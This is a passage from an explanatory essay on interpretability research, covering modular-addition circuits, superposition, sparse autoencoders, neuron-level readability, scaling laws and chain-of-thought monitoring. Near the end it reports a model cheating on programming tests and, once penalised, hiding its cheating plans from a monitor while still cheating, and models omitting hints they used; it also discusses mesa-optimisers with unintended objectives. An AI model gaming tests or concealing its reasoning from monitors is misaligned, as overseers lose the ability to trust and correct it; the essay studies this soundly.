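A formula can match a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured the effect on its loss. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss sharply, but removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse.

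The same analysis explained the timing. At each stage of training, the researchers measured how well the network did using only the five circles and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 epochs it memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400 it gradually built the circles but still relied heavily on stored answers, and its accuracy on new questions hardly changed. Then weight decay removed the stored answers, and accuracy on new questions jumped. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards small weights, this jump never happened in these networks.

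Later work treats the algorithm and the stored answers as competing solutions. The algorithm fits the data with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, researchers used this account to predict that a network could also lose a learned algorithm and return to memorising, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

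The training loss was close to zero for most of this time, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed the network replacing its table of stored answers with an algorithm. The algorithm only adds modulo 113, and the researchers needed a great deal of manual work to find it, even though the network was far smaller than any commercial one.

### The clock and the pizza

A second group, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that slightly different networks seemed to add in a different way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token affects another, and others had attention fixed at a constant. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but the ones with constant attention did not appear to add angles.

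Instead, they averaged the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8. The midpoint of 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, lies in the direction of 2. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on that line, and pairs with other sums have theirs on other lines. The network only needs to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, which is why the method is called Pizza.

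The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies in no slice. A Pizza network's scores should therefore favour its answer less strongly when the numbers are nearly opposite, whereas the distance between them should make no difference in a Clock network. Zhong and his colleagues found this difference. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of questions right using only one circle and 91.4% using three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

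Which of the two methods the networks used changed abruptly as the researchers varied the strength of attention. Many networks used neither, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

Two later papers dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Only 10 meets both conditions. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus,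 as one would expect from this strategy.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong's trained networks and studied all the neurons of a circle together. They found that the supposed Clock network averaged points just as the Pizza network did, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

If they are right, Nanda and his colleagues described the network's output correctly but were partly wrong about how it is computed, even though their account passed every test they set. Passing such tests would therefore not be enough to show that an explanation is fully correct. In all four papers' accounts, the network still generalises by using circles, not by storing its answers, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found the same circular structure.

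### How Claude adds

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and the mechanisms researchers find in them are less tidy. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They replaced parts of the network with units that are easier to interpret, traced how those units influenced one another, and checked the results by changing activity in the original network.

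To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, and included a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path is a stored table and the other path is an estimate, but together they can amount to an algorithm. As long as the estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit determines the correct answer. When the estimate is worse than that, the answer should be wrong by exactly 10. The table also has a wider use than a list of sums would, since the same units were active when the model had to give the publication year of a scientific journal volume, which it could get by adding the volume number to a starting year.

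Claude described the schoolbook method when asked how it got 95: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of how they add, but had learned to add by whatever means lowered the loss, and nothing in training made its explanation match its method. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model cannot reason, but it does make a model's description of its own method poor evidence. This is different when a model writes out the carrying before it answers, because the written digits become part of its input.

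### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about several open models, including versions of Llama 3. They identified the neurons that mattered most for short arithmetic questions and found that most were active in simple patterns. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a range of values for one of the two numbers, or to a remainder. No single neuron computes 158, but their combined effect favours it.

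The models got a question wrong much more often when the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns fitted it than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. In one model whose developers had published copies from different stages of training, these patterns were present early and accounted for most of the model's accuracy throughout training. The researchers say the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorisation.

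Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer the best reply. They studied some of the same models and found that each represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by combining these points much as the Clock method does. A neuron that takes its input from such a helix would be active for a range of results, or for results with a certain last digit, so it would look like a heuristic neuron to anyone who studied it on its own.

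The two accounts may therefore describe the same mechanism at different levels, as the two sides in the Clock and Pizza dispute do. But the models still make mistakes with numbers that long addition would handle easily, and a rough mechanism explains these mistakes better than an exact one. It seems fairest to describe arithmetic within a single run of a large model as a set of rules of thumb that overlap enough to be right most of the time.

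### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict very well without finding the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted their next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas the researchers recovered looked nothing like this, and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

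The test assumes that a little extra training shows what a model already has to build on. A physicist who thought in terms of gravity would need only a few examples to learn to state forces. A model that needs a different formula for every sample has probably learned something more piecemeal.

But a model can predict a planet's path without using forces. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton published his law, and a model that fits an ellipse to the positions it has seen can continue the orbit accurately. Kepler's description is also a general rule, so the result does not show that the model used a loose collection of heuristics. It shows only that the model did not use Newton's law, or did not hold it in a form that further training could easily draw on. The difference between Kepler's rule and Newton's would matter for new cases, because Newton's law also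 covers moons, falling apples and a planet that passes close to another star, unlike a rule about ellipses around one sun.

Vafa and his colleagues found a similar shortcut in models trained on the board game Othello. These models tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves. A program whose training rewards only a legal next move can often ignore the rest of the board.

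### The same picture from two networks

Even correct outputs on every possible input don't determine how a network computes them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture but were produced in very different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point produces an image.

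Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked from a set and received mutated versions of them. Over many rounds this produced recognisable pictures, including a skull, that nobody had set out to make. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks of the same layout to reproduce the finished pictures, and the copies were almost exact.

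Changing single weights showed the difference. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, and the picture still looked like a face. In the trained copy, changing a weight mostly distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and his colleagues call the trained copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation", because it splits up things that belong together, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and mixes things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same fault, and that it limits the models' ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

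The comparison is striking but small, and it favours Picbreeder. The trained network saw one skull with its mouth in one position, so nothing in its training rewarded representing the mouth as a movable part. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull went through many variations, and visitors kept those that changed in interesting ways. A fairer test would train a network on thousands of faces with open and closed mouths. Large models learn from varied data of this sort, so the claim that their representations are fractured remains a hypothesis. The experiment does establish that two networks with the same layout can have nearly identical outputs and very different internal organisation, and that the way people or algorithms search for weights affects which organisation results.

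### Programs that learn from their input

Some learned programs can themselves learn. If a user gives a language model a few invented words with their meanings, the model can often use those words correctly in its reply, although its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this in a controlled setting in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They trained a transformer on long series of number problems. Each series used a new linear rule, similar to the temperature converter but more complex, and gave some examples before asking for the next output. Because the rule changed every time, storing answers didn't help. The trained transformer did about as well on new rules as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line.

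So gradient descent had produced a program that fits lines. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that this program was gradient descent again. One step of the method shows why this is possible. Suppose that the rule is y = wx, that w starts at 0, and that the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. A step of size η then gives

w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

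and the prediction for a new input x is

ηy₁(x₁x) + ηy₂(x₂x) + …

The prediction weights each known output by the product of its input and the new input. Simple attention does the same, since it multiplies the current token with each earlier one and uses the results to weight the information from the earlier tokens. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for 3 is 0.2 × 2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 × 6, which is 6. The attention layer has taken a step of gradient descent without storing a new w in its weights. Von Oswald and his colleagues found that small transformers with simplified attention, trained on such problems, came very close to this solution.

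It is much less certain that language models do the same. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the supporting experiments used simplified networks trained for the purpose. They found that reordering the examples in the input of real language models changed the answers in ways that did not match gradient descent. Fu and colleagues (2023) argued that even on linear problems, transformers improve from layer to layer faster than ordinary gradient descent would, at a rate closer to that of Newton's method, which also uses information about how the slope changes.

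Sometimes a language model seems to learn hardly anything from the examples in its prompt. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models examples of classification tasks with randomly chosen labels, and on many tasks accuracy fell only slightly. The examples served to identify a task the models could already perform. Identifying a familiar task is not enough for the invented words, whose meanings appear only in the input. In-context learning therefore probably involves several mechanisms. The small experiments show that training can produce a real learning algorithm, but not how much of a large model's behaviour depends on one.

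### Looking ahead in chess

A learned program may also search, by considering an action's consequences before choosing it. People wrote AlphaZero's search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network in a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, had learned to search too. They switched off the written search and had the network choose moves in a single run.

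The researchers used puzzles in which the best line consists of a move, a forced reply and a second move. They then replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. In many puzzles, the network's first move depended heavily on its activity on the square where its second move would land. A simple additional program could also identify that second move from the network's internal activity in 92% of cases.

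This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. But the researchers kept only puzzles with one clear line of play that this network solved and a weaker network did not. Following one line is also much simpler than comparing many, which AlphaZero's hand-written search does. In ordinary positions the network may rely mainly on rules of thumb about what good moves look like.

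### Learned optimisers

In the most extreme case, training produces a program that is itself an optimiser, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by an objective represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the loss that people chose, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build such a system to specification.

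A system can get good results without being an optimizer, which searches for ways to reach a goal. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle but does no searching. The people who designed it did that. Similarly, when a network plays chess by stored answers or rules of thumb, gradient descent did the searching during training.

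Hubinger and his colleagues expected search to appear where tasks are varied. A list of good responses to every situation would be far too long, which is much the same reason Block's table is impossible, but a short procedure could work out a good response to each. If training favours compact solutions, as it did in modular addition, it may favour search. But search takes many steps, and a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a few for each token.

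The evidence since then comes mostly from small or specialised networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes on to targets and can easily get one stuck. Nobody had written a search into the network, but the researchers found that it formed plans for each box's route, then extended and revised them over successive steps of calculation. When they altered the plan, the player's moves changed to match, and when they gave the network extra time before moving, its plans improved.

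The Sokoban network meets most of the definition, since it forms plans and drops those that fail. It is harder to show that the network contains a separate objective for scoring plans, and the same is true of the chess network. The transformers that fit lines do reduce an identifiable error, but only on the examples in their input.

A chain of thought gives language models more steps to work out an answer. They can propose an approach, find a mistake and try another, and much of this search is in text that people can read. The search is still learned, because reinforcement learning doesn't specify how to look for an answer.

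## How much of a trained network its makers can follow today

Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 100,000 times as many weights as the small transformer that adds on a clock with 113 hours, and it does much more than add. Whether people can follow a model like that depends on what "follow" means. In most of the research and recent debate, it means explaining in a few words why the network works.

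### The neuron for cats and cars

A natural first step is to find out what each neuron responds to by running many inputs through the network and noting which ones make the neuron most active. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014, some neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many did not. The best-known of these, neuron 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

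Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings. Such neurons make a network hard to explain. For example, neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so nobody can tell from its activity alone which one a picture shows. A large weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron could mean that cats are evidence for whatever the later neuron detects, or that cars are.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may represent a property they share that people have overlooked. *What are polysemantic neurons* uses sleekness as an example. If the neuron represented sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the article reports that in tests of this kind it responded only to cats and cars. Such tests can rule out only the properties someone thought to test.

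### Five concepts in two neurons

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why a network might use the same neuron for several concepts. If each neuron represented one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and dogs alone would require several. The superposition hypothesis is that networks get around this limit by representing each concept with a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap.

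Two neurons can hold five concepts this way. We can plot their activity as a point on a sheet of paper, with one neuron giving the distance across and the other the distance up. Each concept has an arrow of length 1 from the centre, and the five arrows are 72° apart. When a concept is present, the activity moves to the tip of its arrow. Later neurons can then measure how far the activity reaches along each arrow.

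| Arrow | Only concept 1 present | Concepts 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Suppose the later neurons subtract 0.31 from each number and turn anything negative into 0. In the first column, only concept 1 is left, which is correct. In the second column, only concept 2 is left, which is wrong because concept 2 isn't present. Superposition therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together.

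In 2022 researchers at Anthropic and Harvard tested the idea on toy networks trained to compress five numbers into two neurons and then recover them. When the numbers were rarely zero, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each number was zero 90% of the time, the networks arranged all five in a pentagon like the one above. Larger layers can hold far more, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for very many arrows that are nearly at right angles to one another.

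These experiments show that gradient descent can find superposition when the data suit it. But the researchers built the data from separate numbers that were usually zero, and real images and texts may be different. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemantic neurons don't prove a network uses superposition either. Suppose one neuron carries "dog plus apple" and another carries "dog minus apple". Both respond to two unrelated things, but this isn't superposition, because two neurons are holding only two concepts. Adding the neurons and halving the result gives "dog" exactly.

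### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts do overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can explain anything. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It turns the activity x of a layer into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activity from them. Its training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, so the first term measures the rebuilding error. Each f is the strength of one feature, which cannot be negative, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. In the pentagon, the autoencoder could rebuild the tip of arrow 1 from feature 1 alone, at strength 1. It could also mix features 2 and 5, but each would need strength 1.62, making the penalty more than three times as high. Training therefore favours the single feature. Researchers name each feature by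 looking at the texts that activate it.

Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models. One feature was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or showed a picture of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. So at least some features both match something people recognize in the input and affect what the model does.

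The features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude gave an incomplete account of the model. Activity rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original activity. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

A harder test is to feed the rebuilt activity back into the model and see how well it still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available usually made a language model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Tracing a whole mechanism requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda, who led the clock study and now heads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true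 to him, although he thought it was difficult to convert the drop in prediction quality into an amount of computing well.

Researchers had become less optimistic by then. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature for "God" might also be active for anything awe-inspiring, or for text with no visible connection to religion. Using the features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally worked no better than simpler methods. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah, whose team had done much to develop the approach, as saying that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

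### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing goes beyond listing a model's features and tries to explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. It follows how features in one layer activate features in later ones. Lindsey and colleagues, who used it to find the two paths by which Claude adds, also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to the answer Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which it should not have done if it had simply stored "Dallas" with "Austin".

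Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only part of the mechanism. The more readable network they used to trace features produced the same next token as the original in about half of cases. The method also doesn't explain why attention links one token to another, so it can miss the step that matters. Anthropic's summary of the work added that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

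These figures measure different things, namely variation in activity, loss, and the share of prompts that gave satisfying results. None of them is the share of a model's behaviour that people can explain. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their own prompts.

### A shape that cats and cars share

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped make the case for superposition but had come to think it was wrong. His working hypothesis is that people can study the neurons directly, without first untangling them with a second network.

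The essay begins with the neuron for cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a fox's face activates it and a dobermann's does not. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. He revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

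The pool table and the round shapes are good evidence, since nobody would predict either from "cats and cars". They also conflict with the older report that only cats and cars activate the neuron.

The supposed example of superposition in the same network was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A neuron for cars appeared to pass its information to neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing "car" in a combination that later neurons would decode. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron decodes that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. However, researchers have reported other signs of superposition in language models. In early layers, for example, only a combination of neurons detects a compound like "social security", and each of those neurons also responds to many other things.

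Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that have since become common. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer made sense, but he judges 99% to 100% of those in the retrained version easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, but Cammarata reports that they learned coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car. This is his best argument, because the two theories predict different results. The evidence covers one family of image networks, and he judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

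### How a neuron acquires its meanings

Cammarata's own explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, is that a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training, then extends to related patterns, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

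Another neuron, in a large recent model, was active for "pr", for some encoded web addresses, and for some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained words beginning with "pr", and the translations of the Bengali words also began with "pr".

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces. Explaining a neuron by such a link is appealing, but the main danger is that a clever person can find something in common between almost any four things. The explanation is convincing only if it also predicts how the neuron will respond to inputs that weren't used to find it.

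### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is a pole. In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, a project he had started found that only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, were interpretable by its most generous measure. He has since re-examined GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

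| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits |
| Condition | A written explanation predicts the neuron's activity well | The neuron has one main meaning | The pole has one main job, perhaps with related offshoots |
| Share that meets it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

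The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because almost everything changed between the two figures. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and predict the neuron's activity from that explanation alone, then compared the prediction with the real activity. The new figures come from judging whether a neuron's activity has one main subject. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that is weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. That neuron meets the new standard, but it could fail the old one if its explanation were only "the Titanic", which would predict the weaker activity badly.

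Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes a difference. If the positive pole responds to boats and the negative pole to tax law, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but each pole has only one.

The second look at GPT-2 XL at least keeps the model the same. The 70% figure depends mainly on what counts as "one main meaning", and Cammarata says that the percentage varies with the threshold and with how much weak activity is counted. Sample size matters less, because with a sample of 500 the margin of error is only about four percentage points. He left the figures in because early readers felt lost without any.

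### The critics and the technical paper

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not accept the essay's conclusions and answered with a parable.

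Nanda's other worry is harder to address, because it would remain even if every neuron had a clear label. People may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times reports a joking example in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. A network's behaviour does depend on combinations of neurons, and a layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs and far more groups of three.

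*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, appeared on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same series, and tested descriptions of neurons by prediction, which answers part of the complaint about loose definitions. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, since a neuron for Colorado is inactive in most texts.

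In the second, more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then restored the activity that the description implied. For strong activity, this undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. The descriptions therefore capture most of what a neuron does when it is strongly active, but they miss more than a quarter, and replacing every neuron with its description at once would combine all those errors.

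They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each run, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If weak activity matters so little, it is reasonable to judge neurons mainly by their strong activity. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. But they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their conclusion is milder than the title of Cammarata's essay.

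Researchers outside Goodfire had reached similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a language model's activity takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

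Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely, both in texts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in texts about John the Evangelist. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron would find hacking and scripture, and its automatic description does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

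The pessimism of 2023 probably went too far. Three groups have found, in different ways, that neurons in large language models are much more readable than the first automatic tools suggested. It is less clear that superposition was a mistake. Shone and Dunlap's 1% describes what a neuron contributes at one moment, and a neuron could still mean different things at different moments, which is what the pentagon requires.

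### Forecasting the loss

People can also study a network from the outside, as they would study the weather, and predict what a model will be like before they train it. For the loss this works remarkably well. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

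N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. For a model with 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.18. With ten times as many weights and tokens, which takes a hundred times as much computing, it gives 1.94. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found that these constants did not fit DeepMind's own data well and estimated better ones, but kept the form of the formula.

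OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. The companies have mostly kept their more recent figures secret, but *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same. OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

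The formula also helps to judge the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured. By this formula, the larger model above would have a 2.9% higher loss with about a quarter of the computing. This is only a rough guide, because Qwen is a different model with different data, but it suggests that the weak activity is of some use.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A forecast of a model's loss gives little information about what the model will be able to do. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

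Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps come from how people score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
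| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column may rise steadily as models grow, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. They also made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly just by scoring them more harshly.

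Harsh scoring explains many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter, because someone who needs a ten-digit number can't use one with nine correct digits. Harsh scoring also doesn't explain all of them. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with scores that gave partial credit. The clock network is a small example that supports both sides, since it built its algorithm gradually but its accuracy on new questions still jumped.

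Makers can sometimes forecast what a network will be able to do before they train it. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without the extra training. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times the computing. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on such forecasts and found that scores followed a simple trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

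Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well their next model will predict text, but much less accurately which tasks it will be able to do. Neither forecast covers how the model will tend to use its abilities.

### Reading what a model writes before it answers

People can read a model's chain of thought without special tools. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, looked for cases in which an OpenAI model cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model had often written its plan to cheat in plain words. A second model that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cases, while one that saw only the actions and the final answer caught 60%.

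The reasoning a model writes out can leave out things that affect its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about plans to cheat, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. A developer who uses the chain of thought to correct a model therefore risks losing it as evidence.

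### What each kind of following costs

Running a large language model once takes little compute, and it remains the only general way to find out what the model will answer. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predict when a neuron will be active, which is far less than predicting an answer.

Checking every step is a job for computers, and it is difficult because repeated runs can give different results. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server had grouped requests differently from one moment to the next, which changed the order of additions and therefore the rounding. After they rewrote the code to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A developer who accepts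 the lower speed can repeat any run exactly.

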